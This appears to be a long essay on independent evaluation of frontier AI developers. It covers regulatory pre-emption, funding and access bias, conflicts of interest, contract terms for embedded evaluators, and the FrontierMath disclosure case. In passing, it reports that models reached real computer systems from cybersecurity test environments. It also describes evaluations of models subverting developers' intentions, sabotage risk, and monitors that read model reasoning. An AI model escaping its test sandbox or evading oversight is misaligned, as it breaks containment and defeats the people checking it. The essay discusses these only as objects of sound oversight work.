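Swiss evidence supports the same conclusion. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) found that companies' own social and environmental commitments can weaken demands that governments regulate what they do in other countries. But the pressure did not disappear, and in November 2020 a narrow majority of Swiss voters backed a proposal to make companies legally responsible for their conduct abroad. It failed only because it did not also win a majority of the cantons.

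Even where a law is eventually passed, a voluntary scheme may delay it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models the interaction between regulators, companies and activists who can organise boycotts, and finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. The saving may justify the delay in a slowly changing industry, but the trade-off is worse when companies release much more capable models every few months, because the delay may cover the period in which the rules would have mattered most.

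Shared rule-making can also make it less clear who is responsible for a policy. In a second experiment, Kolcava and colleagues told some people that parliament had written a policy itself and others that it had adopted a proposal from a commission of business and NGO representatives. Involving the commission reduced the share of people who named parliament among those responsible for the outcome by about 5 percentage points, whether the policy had succeeded or failed. The effect is small, but it gives politicians a mild incentive to leave difficult questions to such commissions.

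#### How far this carries over to AI

Some features of the AI industry make pre-emption more likely than in environmental policy. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so half a dozen signatures can bring nearly the whole American industry into a scheme, as the White House pledge of September 2026 roughly did. Officials also find it hard to judge whether an AI safety scheme is modest, because they depend largely on developers and evaluators to tell them what a model can do, whereas they can measure chimney emissions.

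The effect may also be smaller in practice. People in the experiments reacted to a scheme they had just read about, while opinion about a real scheme has years to change and would probably change quickly after a serious accident. Corporate action can even increase support for a law by persuading people that there is a problem to solve. Announcements about practices such as cage-free eggs have had this effect in experiments, though it depended on people's politics.

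California, New York and the European Union all legislated despite the companies' voluntary safety frameworks, and Australia plans to, so events so far don't fit the simple version of the argument. The frameworks may instead have lowered the demand for strictness. A law that lets developers describe their own danger thresholds is roughly what one would expect if legislators thought the companies had already done the hard part, but also if they didn't know how to define a threshold and had nothing else to copy. It's hard to see how anyone could now determine which explanation is right.

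Advocates' effort can be displaced as well as voters' demand. Some people in AI safety believe this happened after 2023, when many researchers went to work on evaluations and on commitments to slow down if a test showed danger. They think more of those researchers should have told policymakers that progress was already too fast and argued for direct measures such as liability for harm or limits on data centres. Others reply that hardly any politicians were willing to slow AI down at the time, that interest in evaluations predated the commitments, and that knowing what models can do is useful whatever the policy. The last point seems right to the extent that people are still learning from the tests now that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause. It is much harder to establish what politicians would have accepted, partly because few people asked them.

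None of this evidence quite answers an invited researcher's question. Malhotra and colleagues studied the effect of voluntary programmes, but the researcher usually has to choose between a scheme with her in it and the same scheme without her. If the scheme will go ahead regardless, she is responsible only for how much her joining increases its chance of displacing a law. That increase could be large if legislators are waiting to see whether serious critics join, or close to zero if they have never heard of her.

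A member can reduce this harm by publicly supporting legislation while keeping the seat, much as METR said its scaling policies were no substitute for regulation. If a researcher's agreement prevents her from saying the same, she should count that as a disadvantage of joining.

### Money and access as a filter

In *Experimentation by industrial selection*, Holman and Bruner use the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that industry funding can bias a whole research community without corrupting any individual in it. The bias requires only that researchers use different methods and that the field rewards success. Researchers tend to answer worries about company funding by saying, often truthfully, that nobody has ever told them what to write, but the funding could still bias their field.

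In a simplified example, a hundred research groups each publish one study on whether an industry's products are harmful. Fifty use a method that finds harm in 60% of studies, and the other fifty use one that finds it in 20%. Together they report harm in 40 of the 100 studies (30 plus 10).

A company then gives the second fifty money without conditions, and they publish twice as much. Every researcher still does honest work with the method they already preferred. The second fifty now report harm in 20 of their 100 studies, while the first fifty still report it in 30 of 50, so harm is reported in 50 of all 150 studies, or 33%.

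The effect grows if new groups imitate successful ones. Suppose ten groups that used the first method close, and ten new ones copy the more productive laboratories and get the same funding.

| Situation | Studies using the first method | Studies using the second method | Studies reporting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company funding | 50 | 50 | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Company doubles the second group's output | 50 | 100 | 50 of 150 (33%) |
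| Ten groups then change sides | 40 | 120 | 48 of 160 (30%) |

Public money doesn't automatically fix this, and Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding can seem to promote unbiased inquiry when it does not. If a public agency paid for 60 more studies after the company's grants and awarded them by publication record, 40 would go to the second method and 20 to the first. Those studies would report harm a third of the time, the same rate as in the literature the company had already shaped. To get back to 40%, the agency would have to pay for 50 extra studies that used the first method, so it would have to choose that method deliberately and defend the choice.

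The example shows that researchers' honesty, even when it is beyond doubt, is no evidence that the literature is balanced. It does not show which method is right. If only one product in five is harmful, the company has funded the more accurate researchers and the literature has improved.

In medicine, one favoured method of judging drugs turned out to be badly wrong. For years drug companies funded research that judged heart drugs by whether they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which doctors believed led to sudden death. Several drugs did suppress them, but when a trial funded by the US government counted deaths instead, 63 of 755 heart-attack patients on either of two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

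#### Studies of sponsorship

For the Cochrane systematic review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. There was too little evidence to say whether sponsored and other studies also differed in the harms they reported.

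Sponsored studies did no worse on most of the usual checks for bias, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments properly, and they did slightly better on concealing who got which treatment. The difference therefore probably comes from something these checks don't cover, such as the choice of a weak rival treatment for comparison. Alternatively, companies may know their products well and pay for trials they expect to succeed, which would produce the same pattern without any impropriety. Readers of AI evaluations face the same difficulty, because a competent, honest test does very well on a checklist even when it tests the wrong thing.

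#### The tobacco comparison

Critics of company-funded research often cite the tobacco industry. In January 1954, American cigarette companies announced in hundreds of newspapers that they would fund research into smoking and health, under a respected scientist and an advisory board with no interest in the industry. They chose Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had run the country's main cancer charity. The organization they created later became the Council for Tobacco Research and lasted until the legal settlement of 1998. In 2006, a federal judge found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking and had used the council to do it.

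Much of the science was respectable. The council funded a lot of work on the basic biology of cancer and on causes other than smoking, and the companies could point to it as a sign that the question was still open. K. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed scientists whom the council had funded in 1989 and found that most believed smoking was addictive and caused fatal diseases, so the industry evidently didn't need the scientists it funded to doubt that smoking was harmful.

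*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares technology companies with tobacco companies. It argues that both industries funded academics to look socially responsible, influence universities, steer research questions and find scientists who might be useful allies. At four leading universities, more than half of the tenure-track computer scientists whose funding the Abdallas could trace had received money from large technology companies.

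That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A Google grant for work on databases counts as a tie to Google, but it is hard to see how it would influence a debate about AI regulation, and counting ties doesn't show that anyone's conclusions changed. The comparison with tobacco also has limits. Cigarettes have few benefits to set against their harms, whereas much company-funded computer science is plainly useful. Tobacco companies spent decades denying that their product was dangerous, while the heads of the leading AI companies say publicly that theirs could be catastrophic.

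The comparison still holds for the choice of questions. A developer that openly admits to large risks may still prefer research on risks that better testing could fix to research on whether it should slow down. Strauss, Moure and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, while attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, had declined. Companies have good reasons to test models before releasing them, so this is not a sign of bad faith. But a field that followed company research would do little work on addictive features, medical uses and misinformation, all of which the paper lists among the gaps.

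#### When access does the selecting

For research on the most capable models, access may affect who does the work more than funding does. Suppose ten groups are equally able to examine a developer's unreleased model, but only five will let the company review their write-up before publication. If the developer admits only those five, every outside report on the model will come from a group that accepts company review. Even if all five are scrupulous, they may differ from the other five in ways that affect what they look for, such as how much they trust the company's staff or how much they mind losing access next time.

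Refusing payment doesn't remove this pressure. METR took no fee from OpenAI and still had future invitations in mind when it wrote its report.

A researcher can look for this filter by asking a developer which groups it has turned down and why. She can also check how her own research questions have changed over time. If she has moved towards questions that company access can answer, it may be because they are the best questions or because she can now publish on them. A list of planned projects written before she joined would help her tell which, since people easily forget what they used to find important.

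### Social ties between evaluators and developers

Money and access aside, many people who evaluate frontier models have worked or studied with the people who build them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to do alignment research at OpenAI. Several of her colleagues came from the same few university groups, fellowships and nonprofits as safety researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

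These ties are a large part of what makes the evaluators competent. Somebody who has trained models knows which records a company is likely to keep, which explanations for a strange result are plausible, and when an engineer's answer is evasive. Engineers may also speak more freely to someone they already respect. An assessor with no connections to the field might be independent but miss a crucial log file.

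The same ties can bias judgement without anyone noticing. An evaluator who knows that the safety team is careful may interpret an ambiguous result more favourably than a stranger would. Publishing a harsh finding may embarrass a friend or rule out a future job. People with similar training are also likely to share blind spots. If nearly everyone on both sides thinks it is acceptable to build more powerful models as long as somebody tests them, reviewers are unlikely to examine that belief closely.

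Credit ratings offer some evidence on which effect is stronger, because rating agencies rate companies that may later hire their analysts. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), found that analysts who went to work for a company they had rated tended to inflate its ratings before they moved. By contrast, Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) found that among analysts who rated complex securities, investment banks were more likely to hire the accurate ones. The hope of a job at a bank therefore gave these analysts a reason to do careful work.

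The two findings are compatible. The prospect of a job can improve an evaluator's work if employers reward skill, but it can harm that work if the evaluator is negotiating with the company under review. AI developers want to hire people who are good at finding faults in models, which is a reason for optimism. But there are few such employers, so an evaluator of frontier models who hopes to work for one is quite likely to be judging a future employer.

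Excluding everyone with a connection would therefore be a mistake, and so would treating all connections alike. A former OpenAI employee who has sold her shares and doesn't want to return is probably a safer reviewer of OpenAI than a stranger who hopes to work there next year. Evaluators can disclose past employers, shares they still hold, close personal relationships and any job they are discussing. Teams can pair a former insider with someone from a field such as aviation safety or auditing, who doesn't share the insider's assumptions and has no friends at the company.

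## Negotiating access, publication and funding

An evaluator can prevent some of these problems by settling them in the contract. It has the most bargaining power before it signs, when the developer still wants its name for the announcement. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with prospective embedded evaluators, and Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The evaluators were much smaller than the developers. METR has fewer than fifty full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), while the leading developers employ thousands of people. But both companies had publicly promised to let evaluators in, and few groups could do the work, so the evaluators had more leverage than their size suggests.

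### Questions, access and time

A developer that chooses the questions for an evaluation can limit the review to its strengths. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says third-party assessments can confirm a company's evaluations and claims, and add independent methods and expertise. Confirming claims is useful, but an evaluator who does only that will miss any problem the company has made no claim about.

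A common compromise is for the company to choose the risk and the evaluator to choose the method. OpenAI says it arranged outside testing of GPT-5 along these lines, with teams applying their own methods to risks such as deception and hacking. But evaluators often learn what they should have asked only after seeing some evidence, so they need the right to add questions partway through.

"Access to the model" can mean access to different versions of it. If evaluators get the version that customers use, its safeguards may block the test questions, and the test will show little about what the model could do without them. If they get an early version, it may be weaker than the one the company releases. In 2023, METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 without access to the final model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement from the time acknowledging that the final model had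 relevant improvements, such as better problem-solving. ARC would have had to test that version and do its own fine-tuning (extra training for particular tasks) before anyone could judge the risks reliably.

Access has improved since then. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors of its o3 model early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final candidates for launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

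Evaluators need information and time as well as access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat these as separate aspects of access and warn that evaluators who are short of them may do less rigorous work. They also note that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. An evaluator who accepts the same word in a contract lets the developer define it later.

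Staff often know things that nobody wrote down, such as why the team abandoned a particular test. A weak access clause lets the company choose whom the evaluator may question and have a manager sit in. An engineer with doubts about a safeguard probably won't mention them in front of a manager, so an evaluator should ask for private interviews.

Evaluators can run out of time sooner than they expect. Suppose an evaluator gets a model ten days before release, and needs two days to set up its tests, five to run them and three to analyse the results. If it discovers on the eighth day that a test was faulty, it can't repeat the test before the release. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's team at first had only two days on site and depended on OpenAI to invite it back, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An agreement that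 gave the team a right to more time would have been safer.

Some faults come to light only months later. In summer 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which models had reached real computer systems from external test environments. Irregular, a company that runs such tests, traced its customers' public disclosures to a problem in a single evaluation scenario. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a buyer should be able to find out afterwards whether a faulty set-up affected its tests. The evaluator would then have to keep good enough records to answer. Readers of a published evaluation have as much reason as buyers to want the correction.

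### Redaction, publication and termination

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret, and evaluators can offer to protect it in return for access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes background checks, six levels of confidentiality, and training in which staff practise answering awkward questions. Only the researchers working on a model's evaluation can see what the model writes. These precautions don't remove the risk. METR's *Updates* disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

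A weak redaction clause lets the developer remove anything "confidential" and forbids the evaluator from mentioning the removal. METR and Redwood Research accepted similar terms when they each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, from 21 July to 11 August 2026. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers of the summary therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI removed anything important. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

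METR got better terms for its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025. Lucas Sato of METR publicly listed what the evaluators had left out, including details of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. Readers had to take his word that the conclusions were unaffected, but they knew what kind of evidence was missing.

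Terms can differ between two reviews by the same evaluator for the same company. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic provided the unredacted version and METR commented on the redactions planned for the public one. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research also relied substantially on unpublished evidence, but METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to omit it. An evaluator should therefore ask for the right to comment on omissions in each review.

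A clause that requires the developer's approval for publication works as a veto even if the developer never refuses, because the developer can delay until nobody cares about the model any more. A fixed period for requesting redactions solves this. If the company requests none within fifteen working days, for example, the evaluator can publish. It also helps to let the developer control which non-public facts are disclosed but not what the evaluator concludes. The developers in METR's Frontier Risk Report approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. This division is reasonable, although a developer could still make a harsh conclusion look unsupported by blocking disclosure of the facts behind it.

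A developer gives up very little by letting evaluators say what they did not see. Stating that "we could not interview the team that trained the model", for example, reveals no trade secret. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default, including enough detail for readers to judge an evaluation's limits. An evaluator can follow that advice only if its contract permits such disclosure.

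Termination is easy to overlook while both sides are on good terms. If the developer can end the agreement at will and demand the return of all materials, it can stop an investigation just as the evaluator finds something. The agreement should let the evaluator announce that the work ended early, give the reason as it understands it, and publish its existing findings under the same redaction rules. Promising a report by a certain date also helps, because outsiders will notice if it doesn't appear.

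### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Reuters described the terms:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Named evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions | – |
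| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic gives six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams. It also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The METR employees can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

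These are the strongest publication rights either company has publicly described for an evaluator. Bargaining appears to have helped secure them, since a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had published a proposal in which it asked for private staff interviews, prompt publication, and disclosure of redactions and access limits. Anthropic's terms match much of that proposal.

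The excluded information could still matter. Customer data has little to do with most questions about a model's behaviour, but architecture may be more relevant. A model's design partly determines how much reasoning it can do without writing it down, which matters to evaluators who rely on reading its written reasoning. METR says its report will describe the limits of its work, so readers should at least learn whether the exclusions hindered the evaluation.

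Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners in the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access but overstates its power. METR can only publish, while bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't refuse to have them.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and has a much weaker position. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review. A trial period is sensible for an untested partner, but it means SecureBio is judging a company that will then decide whether to promote it. Setting the conditions for promotion in advance, such as meeting security rules and deadlines,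 would mostly fix this problem.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November 2026. The agreements cover alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use, a period that rules starting at "release" tend not to cover. OpenAI promised the evaluators some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with staff. The scope and terms differ for each evaluator.

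Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them from the announcement: training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

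The list is a good argument for embedded access. An outsider with a copy of the model could test the second claim, but not the others. To test the first, Apollo needs records of what training rewarded. To test the third, it needs to know what the models did while OpenAI's staff were using them. To test the fourth, it needs access to both the models' reasoning and the monitors that read it.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, and even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

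Another clause limits what Apollo can publish from employees' statements. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from system logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company decide whether Apollo can publish what employees say about anything that left no record.

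METR's first assessment concerns misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. The largest run is a sensible place to start, but METR had asked for more. Mother Jones noticed that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR's October proposal.

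Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, which seems right. The work may make the models safer, but it should not count as an outside assessment of OpenAI. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, can work only with models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

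Mother Jones concluded that the assessments don't look independent at all. (Its parent company has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses.) That verdict is too harsh on Apollo's publication terms, which protect unfavourable findings fairly well. The criticism of access is stronger. OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to, can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and often approves individual members of the research teams. Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but they can't tell which interviews never took place unless the report says so. Apollo's right to list what it couldn't assess is therefore more important than it may appear.

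### The September pledges

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes close to this standard, with the exclusions Anthropic announced, but SecureBio's does not. Mowshowitz and Mother Jones both judge that OpenAI's first four agreements fall short of it.

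In October, METR said that people studying unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. An evaluator can apply this standard by asking the developer what an employee doing the same job would have that the evaluator won't. The answer will probably be more informative than a phrase such as "deep access", which Goodfire used for its arrangement.

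The White House accord of 29 September commits companies to much less. Its six signatories, including SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, promised only to work with an outside auditor or evaluator to assess their safety practices, NPR reported. The one-page document, which President Trump called "morally binding", also makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. CNBC pointed out that the plans did not yet specify who would pay the evaluators, what access they would get or how they would report.

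Both companies' agreements plausibly satisfy the accord, but a short review by a consultancy that the company had paid and could silence might also satisfy it. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was retreating from employee-level access, but hoped the pilot would be a step towards it. A later phase with broader access would confirm that it was.

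### Staff who talk to evaluators

Access to a company's staff is of little use to evaluators if the staff are afraid to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, and a spokesperson said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages.

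OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was committed to embedding external assessors and that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

Both accounts could be true, since sharing information with an evaluator could be what OpenAI considered a breach of its policy. Outsiders can't tell from the public statements what the employees shared, with whom, or whether they had permission. A company has to be able to punish people who pass secrets to outsiders without permission. But the remaining employees don't know these details either, and many will conclude that it is safest to say nothing to an evaluator.

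A contract can reduce this fear without excusing real leaks. It can name the evaluators, state which kinds of information staff may share with them, and promise that the company will not punish anyone for sharing it in good faith. The company should then send that promise to all its staff, since it won't reassure engineers who haven't seen it. Evaluators should also ask for a way for staff to raise concerns without their managers finding out.

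### Developer fees

The simplest way to fund an evaluation is for the developer to pay for it. The developer creates the risk and has the money, and the evaluator can hire staff without waiting for a grant. Contracts usually try to protect the evaluator's independence by making the fee the same whatever the result. This is necessary but gives limited protection, because the developer can hire a different evaluator next time.

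An evaluator that gets $4 million of its $10 million annual income from one developer would lose 40% of that income if the developer left, and it would know this even if the developer never threatened to leave. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need financial independence and need to know whether clients will stop hiring them after an unfavourable report.

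Some of the best evidence on the problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent inspectors rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

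The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much pooled payment would achieve alone. Rechecking a chimney's emissions is also easier than rechecking a judgement about whether a model is deceptive. Still, the auditors had been reporting false results under an arrangement much like a developer picking and paying its evaluator, and they became far more honest when the arrangement changed.

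### Philanthropy, pooled funds and public money

Evaluators funded by philanthropy don't need to charge developers a fee. METR depends on this kind of funding, from supporters that include foundations and individual donors. It says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It does accept large amounts of free model use from developers. This is a smaller conflict of interest than having developers pay its salaries, but a group that has built its research around free access would find it hard to do without.

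An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies may still have a financial connection to them through its donors. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports METR, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. This doesn't show that the money affects METR's work, and a donor who is worried about AI may want a harsh report even about a company he has invested in. Evaluators should still disclose their donors' major holdings where they know of them.

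Philanthropic money can also arrive and stop quickly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Few other evaluators could expect to raise as much. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small for the amount of evaluation people now want.

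One proposal is for frontier companies to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing in the founding members and the first money. Pooling makes an evaluator less likely to lose funding over a critical report. If five developers each contribute $2 million, a developer that dislikes a finding would have to leave the pool to stop paying the evaluator that wrote it, and people would notice.

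The link between evaluators and the companies remains if the companies control the pool's spending. A fund run by a forum of developers could stop choosing an evaluator that they all find difficult. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* therefore recommends mixed funding in which no funder dominates, and no board seats for AI companies. It cites the precedent of Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because a good rating helps them sell cars. A good safety rating might help AI companies sell models to banks and hospitals, but it would be less useful to a company that mostly runs its best models internally.

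Public money can pay for work that no company wants. METR receives support from the UK AI Security Institute and has a small technical contract with the European AI Office. But public funding is vulnerable to political change, as members of the NIST consortium discovered when a new administration rewrote the consortium's remit. A mandatory levy on developers, spent by an independent body, would be more stable than voluntary contributions or annual budgets, although a legislature could still abolish it.

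Governments can also license evaluators and leave companies to hire them. Fathom, an American policy nonprofit, has promoted this idea since 2025 under the name "independent verification organizations". Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte included it in a bill they introduced in July 2026, and California has since enacted two laws on the subject, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that evaluators without government oversight could come to depend on the laboratories for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". The threat of losing a licence would discourage that. The threat would work much better if the government also assigned evaluators to companies, since otherwise each company could look for the most lenient licensed firm.

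### Other business with the developer

The fee for an evaluation may be small compared with the other money that passes between the evaluator and the developer. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year after accounting fraud, and in 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit.

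A group of AI evaluators has asked for a similar separation, arguing in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess (reported in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Before embedded evaluation began, Bansal and Maini (2024) warned in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* about the financial incentives of private evaluators such as Scale AI, and said that their evaluations can be biased even when the evaluators act in good faith.

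Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, fails the letter's test on any ordinary reading. Its AI business, Faculty, is to test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether models act in line with human values. Accenture is so large that the evaluation fee is unlikely to matter much to it, but it has also run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe for some important use, the finding could make work harder for Accenture's consultants.

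Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly and defended this by citing the work's importance and urgency. It also said that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, and acknowledged that there were no settled standards for access, reporting or payment. The urgency is a fair reason to begin with a firm that has staff available, but not to keep the arrangement once nonprofits with their own money are ready to do the same work, as METR now is. In the meantime, Anthropic and Accenture could publish the value of their other business with each other, and Accenture could make sure nobody at Faculty earns more when Claude sells well.

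A rule about existing business might not cover a possible sale of the evaluator. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence. There would be less reason to trust the independence of an evaluator still hoping for such an offer, so the contract should also rule out talks about a purchase during the assessment.

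### FrontierMath and late disclosure

Evaluators often ask other people for test questions, advice or the use of their names, and these contributors need to know about the funding before they start. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems developed with leading mathematicians. The models then available solved only 2% of them. A month later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% (Pillay, 2024, *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*). At about the same time, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark.

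In January 2025 a LessWrong user complained that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train its models on the problems.

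Nobody showed that OpenAI had broken the agreement. When Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, it scored about 10%, but both the model and the set of problems had changed since December, so the difference from the December score doesn't show cheating. People who suspected OpenAI had little evidence beyond what OpenAI and Epoch said, and Epoch had just admitted to keeping the relationship secret.

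If the mathematicians had been told earlier, they could have declined to contribute, or asked Epoch for a written ban on training and a larger set of problems that OpenAI couldn't see. By January they had already handed over their problems, and an apology couldn't undo that. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six significant contributors had been unaware of OpenAI's privileged access and that most were not sure they would have taken part if they had known.

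Anyone who receives a similar invitation should ask who is paying, who will own the work, who can see it before publication, and whether a contract prevents the organiser from answering any of these questions. An organiser who can't say whether such a contract exists is probably bound by one. The evaluator should refuse any clause that forbids it to tell contributors about the funder.

### Terms to ask for

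Few evaluators will get everything they want. If they have to compromise, it is usually better to accept narrower access than to give up the right to describe its limits. Readers can allow for those limits if the report states them, but will otherwise overestimate the report. Each column in the table adds to the one on its left or replaces it with something stronger.

| Term | Minimum | Better | Best |
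|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Evaluator chooses the methods | Evaluator can add questions during the work | Evaluator chooses the questions |
| Models and information | The version due for release | Internal models, their reasoning and training records | Whatever an employee doing the same job would have |
| Staff | Answers from the team responsible | Interviews with people the evaluator picks | Private interviews and written protection for staff |
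| Time | Enough to repeat a faulty test | A right to extend the work if new evidence appears | Continuing access |
| Redaction | Narrow written grounds, and a right to say that redactions exist | A right to explain how they affect the conclusions | A right to dispute them publicly |
| Publication | A right to publish conclusions and list what the evaluator did not see | A fixed deadline for the developer's comments | No need for the developer's approval |
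| Payment | A public fee that doesn't depend on the result | Several funders, none of them under review | A compulsory pool, with an independent body assigning evaluators |
| Other business | Full disclosure, including to contributors | No significant business with the developer | No talks about jobs or a purchase during the work |
| Termination | A right to announce it | Notice, and a right to publish findings so far | No early end without an independent body's consent |

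## Refusing, walking out and resigning

An evaluator who can't get acceptable terms can refuse to sign, and a member who finds the terms don't work can leave. People call several different acts a boycott, and these acts put different kinds of pressure on a body.

A researcher who declines an invitation doesn't lend the body their name, but the convenor can usually invite someone else. In a joint boycott, several invited people or groups agree to stay away until the body meets a condition, which makes the seats harder to fill. In a walkout, participants leave while others are still drafting. A member who resigns and publishes their reasons has often already lost the argument, and can mainly affect what outsiders think of the result.

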